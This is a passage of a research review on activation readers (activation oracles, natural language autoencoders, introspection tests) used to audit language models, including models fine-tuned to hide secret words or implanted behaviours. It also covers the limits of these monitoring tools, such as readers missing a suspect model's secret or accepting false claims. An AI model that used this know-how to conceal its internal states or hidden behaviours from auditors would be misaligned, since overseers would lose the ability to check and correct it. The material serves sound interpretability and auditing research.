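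The experiment on missing information doesn't check, for example with a successful linear probe, that Qwen's activations at those phrases distinguish the two problems. If they don't, no reader could pass. Jakkli and colleagues also found some positive signs. When they steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, an AO detected this before the model's text visibly changed. AOs also predicted the preceding tokens with an F1 score of 45 percent, compared with 19.5 percent for a language model that had only the tested words, although this is still text inversion.

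Bauer and colleagues introduced the new training questions described earlier to address this problem. The questions made AOs less vague but hardly more capable, so the results don't show that AOs can read states that can't be inferred from the text.

### Predicting what the model would do

A reader's explanation of why a model behaved as it did should help predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* on behaviour nobody had planted. Their automated system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected responses, edits the prompts and measures the effect.

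In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave 2 to 9 as the range of numbers that a function called `randomNum(max, min)` would return, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The parameter names caused the mistake, which appeared in 26 of 30 responses but in only 1 of 30 after the system renamed the parameters `a` and `b`.

They then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript and a proposed edit and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. Some versions of Opus could also use an AO, an NLA or a sparse autoencoder on the target model. None of these tools improved its predictions for either Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B, and they didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. Opus used the tools' output, but the cases where this helped were offset by others where it misled. The NLA's descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other for only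 0.6 percent of the edits that did change the behaviour.

This is strong evidence against using these readers to explain everyday behaviour when a capable model can study the transcript. It doesn't contradict the results on secrets, because a secret is missing from the transcript by design. The limitation may also lie more in the activations than in the readers, since an activation comes from one prompt and may contain little about what the model would have done with another. Bazzani and Mossing suggest this after testing whether NLA descriptions show that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer. Scores on that test stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and adding activations from more layers and positions to the NLA's input didn't help.

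### Naming a state without explaining it

Even a description based entirely on the activation may fail to explain it. Šekrst and Geld imagine an NLA writing that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as much as the new wording changed the reconstruction, regardless of what the state does.

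In one experiment, Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. When researchers replaced the model's feature for Texas with one for California, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This suggests that the Texas feature played a part in the original answer.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* supports the argument with measurements. The reconstructor always distinguished a description of the right activation from descriptions of others, but it barely distinguished a description from a copy with one false claim. A typical false claim replaced "trademark" with "copyright". These changes increased the reconstruction's error by 0.06 degrees on average, less than the 1.78 degrees from a light paraphrase that kept every claim. A description of another conversation increased the error by 23.86 degrees.

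These false claims all concerned the text, so a person with the transcript could have spotted them. Claims about plans remain untested, and the reconstructor might handle them better or worse. Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by adding a reward from a language model that checked them, but it could check only claims about the text and its likely continuation. Claims about the target model's inner state did not affect this reward, so the method improves the part of a description that we could have checked ourselves.

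Chalnev's comparison with linear probes, described earlier, shows a different gap. His descriptions were specific enough to identify an activation but left out information that the probes could find in it.

### Tests that separate a state from the text

The table shows which alternative explanations each kind of test can exclude.

| Test | Excludes recovered text | Excludes the reader's own knowledge | Tests what the state does |
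|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the reader with an equally knowledgeable model that has the full text | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep the text fixed and change the target model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Keep the nearby words fixed and change the earlier context | Only nearby text | Yes | No |
| Use the description to predict an intervention, then run it | No | No | Yes |

Changing the target model while keeping the text fixed shows most clearly where the information came from. The Taboo experiment with three models, described earlier, did this, and neither the text nor the NLA's own knowledge can explain its result. PersonaQA with shuffled attributes uses the same idea when the reader has never seen the biographies.

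That test still doesn't show whether the word affects the model's behaviour. To show that, researchers would need to use each description to predict, before the experiment, which direction to remove, and then check that removing it changes that model's hints but not the other models' hints. The prediction should also be more accurate than one a capable model makes from the transcript alone. No reader has yet passed this combined test.

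Auditors of real models don't have planted secrets, but they often have versions of the same model from different stages of training. They can run these versions on identical text and give the activations to one fixed reader. If the reader's descriptions consistently differ between versions, the text can't be the reason, and the auditors can use interventions to investigate a specific change in the model.

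## Whether a model reads its own activations better than another model does

Most activation readers start as copies of the model they explain. One view is that this gives them an advantage, because a copy's later layers can already use the target model's activations as the target would. Another view is that activations can be treated like any other unfamiliar input. Language models learned to read the output of image encoders that share no weights with them, so any capable model with a suitable projector should be able to read another model's activations.

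### Models trained to explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li and colleagues test the first view directly. They trained several models, the readers, to describe the SAE features of one target, Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B and the 70-billion-parameter Llama received the vectors through a linear projection trained along with the rest of the reader. The table shows the correlation, multiplied by 100, between the responses predicted from each reader's descriptions and the target's real responses. The readers were trained only on features, so the last two columns test them on unfamiliar kinds of vector.

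| Reader | New features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, aligned projection | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

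The target explained its own activations much better than Qwen did, but Llama-3-8B, an earlier model in the same family, explained them just as well. The model reading the activations therefore doesn't need to be the target, as long as its own activations are similar.

The two rows for the 70B model show how much the score depends on translation. In the second row, the projection had already learned to turn the small model's activations into the large model's activations for the same text. This closed the gap on features and more than doubled the score on full activations. The remaining gap may also come from the projection, which had adapted to feature directions. Pepper and colleagues found that a full matrix can handle unfamiliar directions badly. The untrained Llama needed no projection and beat both foreign readers on full activations, although its score is the best from five injection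 scales.

A reader similar to the target also needs less training data. With 0.8 percent of the training features, Llama reached 71 to 89 percent of its final scores on four measures, while Qwen reached 24 to 66 percent of its own final scores, which were lower.

Li and colleagues then tested whether models could predict the results of experiments on Qwen3-8B. Asked what happens if an activation is replaced, a trained copy of Qwen gave exactly the right answer 64 percent of the time and a trained Llama 54 percent. Asked what happens if a hint is removed from a multiple-choice question, the copy scored 83 percent and Llama 58 percent. Untrained Qwen scored only 5 and 9 percent on the two questions, so the copy's advantage appears only after training.

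The gap is largest on the hint questions, where the reader sees the question in words and receives no activation. A copy of Qwen can work out what it would answer without the hint, whereas Llama has to learn which questions Qwen gets wrong. The advantage here comes from sharing the weights that produce the behaviour, so it is not evidence about how well a model reads vectors. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) likewise reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning how they tend to respond.

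### Reading another model's activations

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* supports the second view. Its readers answered questions about a text using one activation from Llama-3.1-8B, passed to them through a large trained adapter. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words, allowing gaps, that an answer shares with the correct one.

| Reader of Llama-3.1-8B | ROUGE-L |
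|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | 0.286 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.239 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.274 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.283 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.296 |

Llama was slightly better at reading its own activations than Qwen3-4B, a model half its size. Its lead came entirely from questions about specific facts (0.295 against 0.265), and it was marginally behind on classification and summaries. The difference almost disappeared when the other reader was the same size as Llama, and the 14B reader did better than Llama.

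Qwen3-4B also read its own activations less well than those of any other model tested, scoring 0.254 on itself and 0.299 on Yi-1.5-34B. This shows that the choice of which model to read can matter more than whether the reader is the same model. It doesn't show that a different model is a better reader, because larger models' activations may contain more recoverable text.

Zhao and colleagues had models write out the source text from activations. They found that a model reading its own activations did better at first than another model reading them, but later lost this advantage. The table gives the average score for gist and detail.

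| Target | Reader | Before preference training | After one round | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Itself | 0.458 | 0.511 | 0.608 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.624 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Itself | 0.473 | 0.523 | 0.587 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | Qwen3-4B | 0.411 | 0.503 | 0.638 |

The small reader's final lead is less certain than it looks, because the judge, Qwen3-32B, could favour a reader from its own family. But the 4B reader at least matched a 24B model reading its own activations. Together with the results on training data, this suggests that a copy of the model being read starts out better at reading its activations, but that a different model can match it with enough training, at least for recovering text.

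A foreign reader doesn't always need labelled examples either. Meng and colleagues ran the same text through two Gemma models of different sizes and trained an affine map $A(h) = Wh + b$ to turn one model's activations into the other's. To translate a feature direction $v$, they take the change it causes in the map's output:

$$A(h + v) - A(h) = Wv$$

The bias cancels, and the existing reader for the larger model can then describe $Wv$. The two models are from the same family and split text into the same tokens, which makes the mapping easier to learn.

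Small readers also take less compute to train. For a 12B Gemma target, using a 4B reader cut the main training stage from 26.5 to 11.6 GPU-hours per pass through the data.

### Text content and effects on behaviour

These findings can be compatible because the tasks require different abilities. Suppose the target model turns a text $x$ into an activation $h$, and its remaining layers $F$ turn $h$ into an output $F(h)$. To answer a question about the text, the reader has to infer $x$ from $h$, which any model that is good at language can learn to do. To answer a question about what would happen if $h$ were replaced by $h'$, the reader has to compare $F(h)$ with $F(h')$. A copy of the target already has $F$ in its weights, while another model has to approximate $F$ from examples.

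The evidence mostly fits this account. Foreign readers caught up with the target on tests that used questions about text, but Li and colleagues found that the target was clearly better at predicting the results of interventions. Describing a feature means identifying the kind of text that activates it, which is closer to answering questions about text, and the 70B reader with a good projection matched the target on this task.

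However, the experiments also used different adapters. Li and colleagues' foreign readers had a linear projection, while the Qwen readers in *Universal Activation Verbalizer* had a much larger adapter. Training a foreign reader with the larger adapter on the intervention questions would show whether the translation or the missing $F$ limits its performance.

If a copy is best at reading effects, the first view matters more to an auditor, because a hidden motive matters through its effect on behaviour. But the weights that let a copy predict the target's behaviour also let it answer without using the activation.

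### Reporting on a current state

A trained copy reading a saved vector differs from a model reporting on its current state. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not self-explanation in the strictest sense, because training changes the reader while the target stays fixed. The vector also comes from a finished run, and the prompt marks where it is. A model reporting on its current state has to detect that state without a marker while computing its answer.

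Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether Claude models can detect and name a concept injected into their activations. For each of 50 words, Lindsey made a concept vector by taking the activation for that word and subtracting the average for other words. He told the model that a thought might be injected, added the vector to its activations and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

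Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time at the best layer, roughly two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the production models reported an injection in 100 trials without one. The order of the answer matters because steering alone can make a model name the concept, but saying first that it detects something requires some internal signal that its state is unusual. The injected vectors didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no.

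In another test, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as intended when Lindsey added the vector for bread to its activations from before the reply. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations and not only on the text.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that models may be detecting an unusual state in general rather than altered activations specifically. Lindsey's main test can't separate the two because they occur on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often labelled these trials as injections, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. The researchers couldn't run this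 test on Lindsey's models, so we don't know whether those would do better.

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, 2026) found that an injection made a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, more likely to say yes to a question about an injected thought, but it increased yes answers to "Is the Moon made of green cheese?" by just as much. They therefore ask the model which of several sentences contains the injection, so a general tendency to say yes can't help it answer correctly.

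A vector injected into a model's activations leaves an obvious trace, so a model that learns to report it need not be able to inspect its other computations. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation into one of nine sentences. The base version of OLMo 3 32B located the altered sentence 89.6 percent of the time, and a linear probe on its activations did so 99.1 percent of the time. Early in training, the probe was already 98.3 percent accurate while the model's answers were at chance. Even on a network with random weights, the probe was 37 percent accurate, where chance is 11 percent.

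A decoder trained to read a model's activations can also be more accurate than the model's own report. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a decoder that named injected concepts much more often than the model they were injected into did, even though the decoder was not trained on injected vectors.

### Making self-reports better

Models can detect more than they report by default. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces detection in Gemma-3-27B to two groups of features. The first responds to many kinds of injection and suppresses the second, which otherwise promotes the answer "No". *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found a similar division among attention heads. Some influence whether the model reports a change, and others, in a later layer, help select the position it names.

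If a model answers "No" by default, weakening that default should improve detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that removing the direction associated with refusals raised detection from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. Training a single bias vector raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points without adding false alarms. As with Pepper and colleagues' bias, the model must already have had the information.

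A prompt can somewhat improve a model's reports about its own activations. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found that a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters usually denied an injection even though its middle layers showed signs of detecting it. Adding a document to the prompt that argued AI introspection is possible raised detection from 0.3 to 39.9 percent and false alarms by only 0.6 percentage points. It also raised the information in the model's answers about which of nine concepts was present from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. The model still identified the concepts poorly, since perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would carry 3.17 bits.

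Hahami and colleagues trained models directly on their own altered runs. Averaged over layers and strengths, Llama-1B's accuracy at identifying which of ten sentences had been altered rose from 9.6 to 60.6 percent. Accuracy at judging which of two injections is stronger rose from 30.2 to 52.2 percent, and they report this as the skill carrying over. Chance on that task is 50 percent, so the average gives little evidence of a general ability. On the original task, the 8B model improved only from 16.8 to 28.3 percent.

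*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model state the behaviours it has learned, which is closer to an audit. The paper reports the best results so far on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with implanted behaviours that were trained not to disclose them, even though the adapter had never trained on similar models. The claims still come from the model being audited, with its weights modified to make it disclose more, so an auditor would want to check each one against the model's behaviour.

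### When the target model has changed

An auditor often has a reader for one version of a model and needs to examine a newer version, which falls between the same model and a foreign one. Llama-3-8B successfully explained Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that an old reader should still work after modest changes to the model. Torrielli and colleagues also found that unchanged NLAs could name words that models were later fine-tuned to hide.

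Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how far this extends. For each fine-tuned model they computed how much its activations had moved, as a share of the original model's usual variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\mathrm{MSE}(h_{\text{new}}, h_{\text{old}})}{\sigma^2}$$

They then compared the fraction of variance explained (FVE) by the old NLA before and after fine-tuning. The table covers 20 Taboo players for each model.

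| Model | Shift, neutral prompts | Change in FVE | Shift, Taboo prompts | Change in FVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | +0.09 | 0.30 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | +0.05 | 0.52 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.18 | −0.08 | 0.72 | −0.31 |

Light fine-tuning did little harm to the old NLA's performance, except in Llama. But the old NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

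A steady FVE suggests that the activations are still in a format the NLA can use, but it doesn't show that the NLA can describe what changed. With a shift of 0.09, missing the change completely would lower FVE by only about 0.09 if the change were unrelated to the NLA's other errors. The change an auditor cares about may be even smaller.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtracted the old model's activations from the new one's on the same text, as Karvonen and colleagues had done with Activation Oracles. They used neutral prompts that never mentioned the secret and gave the differences to the old NLAs. The NLAs produced the secret word for most of the Taboo players. The best positions often came before the user's message, where the activation is the same whatever the user asks, so the auditor doesn't need to find a prompt that triggers the behaviour. The results for "book" and "song" are weaker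 evidence because the NLAs produced those words for other players too.

An NLA trained on whole activations may not be able to read a difference between two activations. As a test, the researchers combined activations as in "king − man + woman", and at the word's own position the descriptions named the expected answer 80 to 87 percent of the time. But that sum still contains one full share of whatever all activations have in common, while a difference between two models' activations contains almost none and so is less like the NLA's training data. Further training on differences raised the share of descriptions that named the secret word of new players from 9.2 to 35.8 percent for Qwen's NLA, but only from 5.9 to 10.0 percent for Gemma-3-12B's.

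Broader changes were harder to identify. Three versions of Qwen had learned harmful tendencies from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. An auditing agent with NLA descriptions of the differences scored an average of 2.7 out of 5, compared with 3.2 with an Activation Oracle and 3.6 with an earlier method that needs no training. An agent that could only question the models scored 1.8. The NLA's descriptions usually opened with the genre and format of a text, and the agent tended to mistake this recurring wording for the main finding.

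An auditor can therefore start with the old reader, check its FVE on the new model's activations if it is an NLA, and use it to read the differences between the two versions. If the FVE collapses, as it did for Qwen2.5-Coder, the reader needs retraining, or at least a new adapter in front of it. Because training on a suspect model's activations can make a reader unable to detect that model's secret, the auditor should also try using ordinary text to train a map from the new model's activations to the old format, as Meng and colleagues did between Gemma models, without changing the old reader's weights. The map could also learn to remove the secret, so it needs testing on a model whose secret is known.
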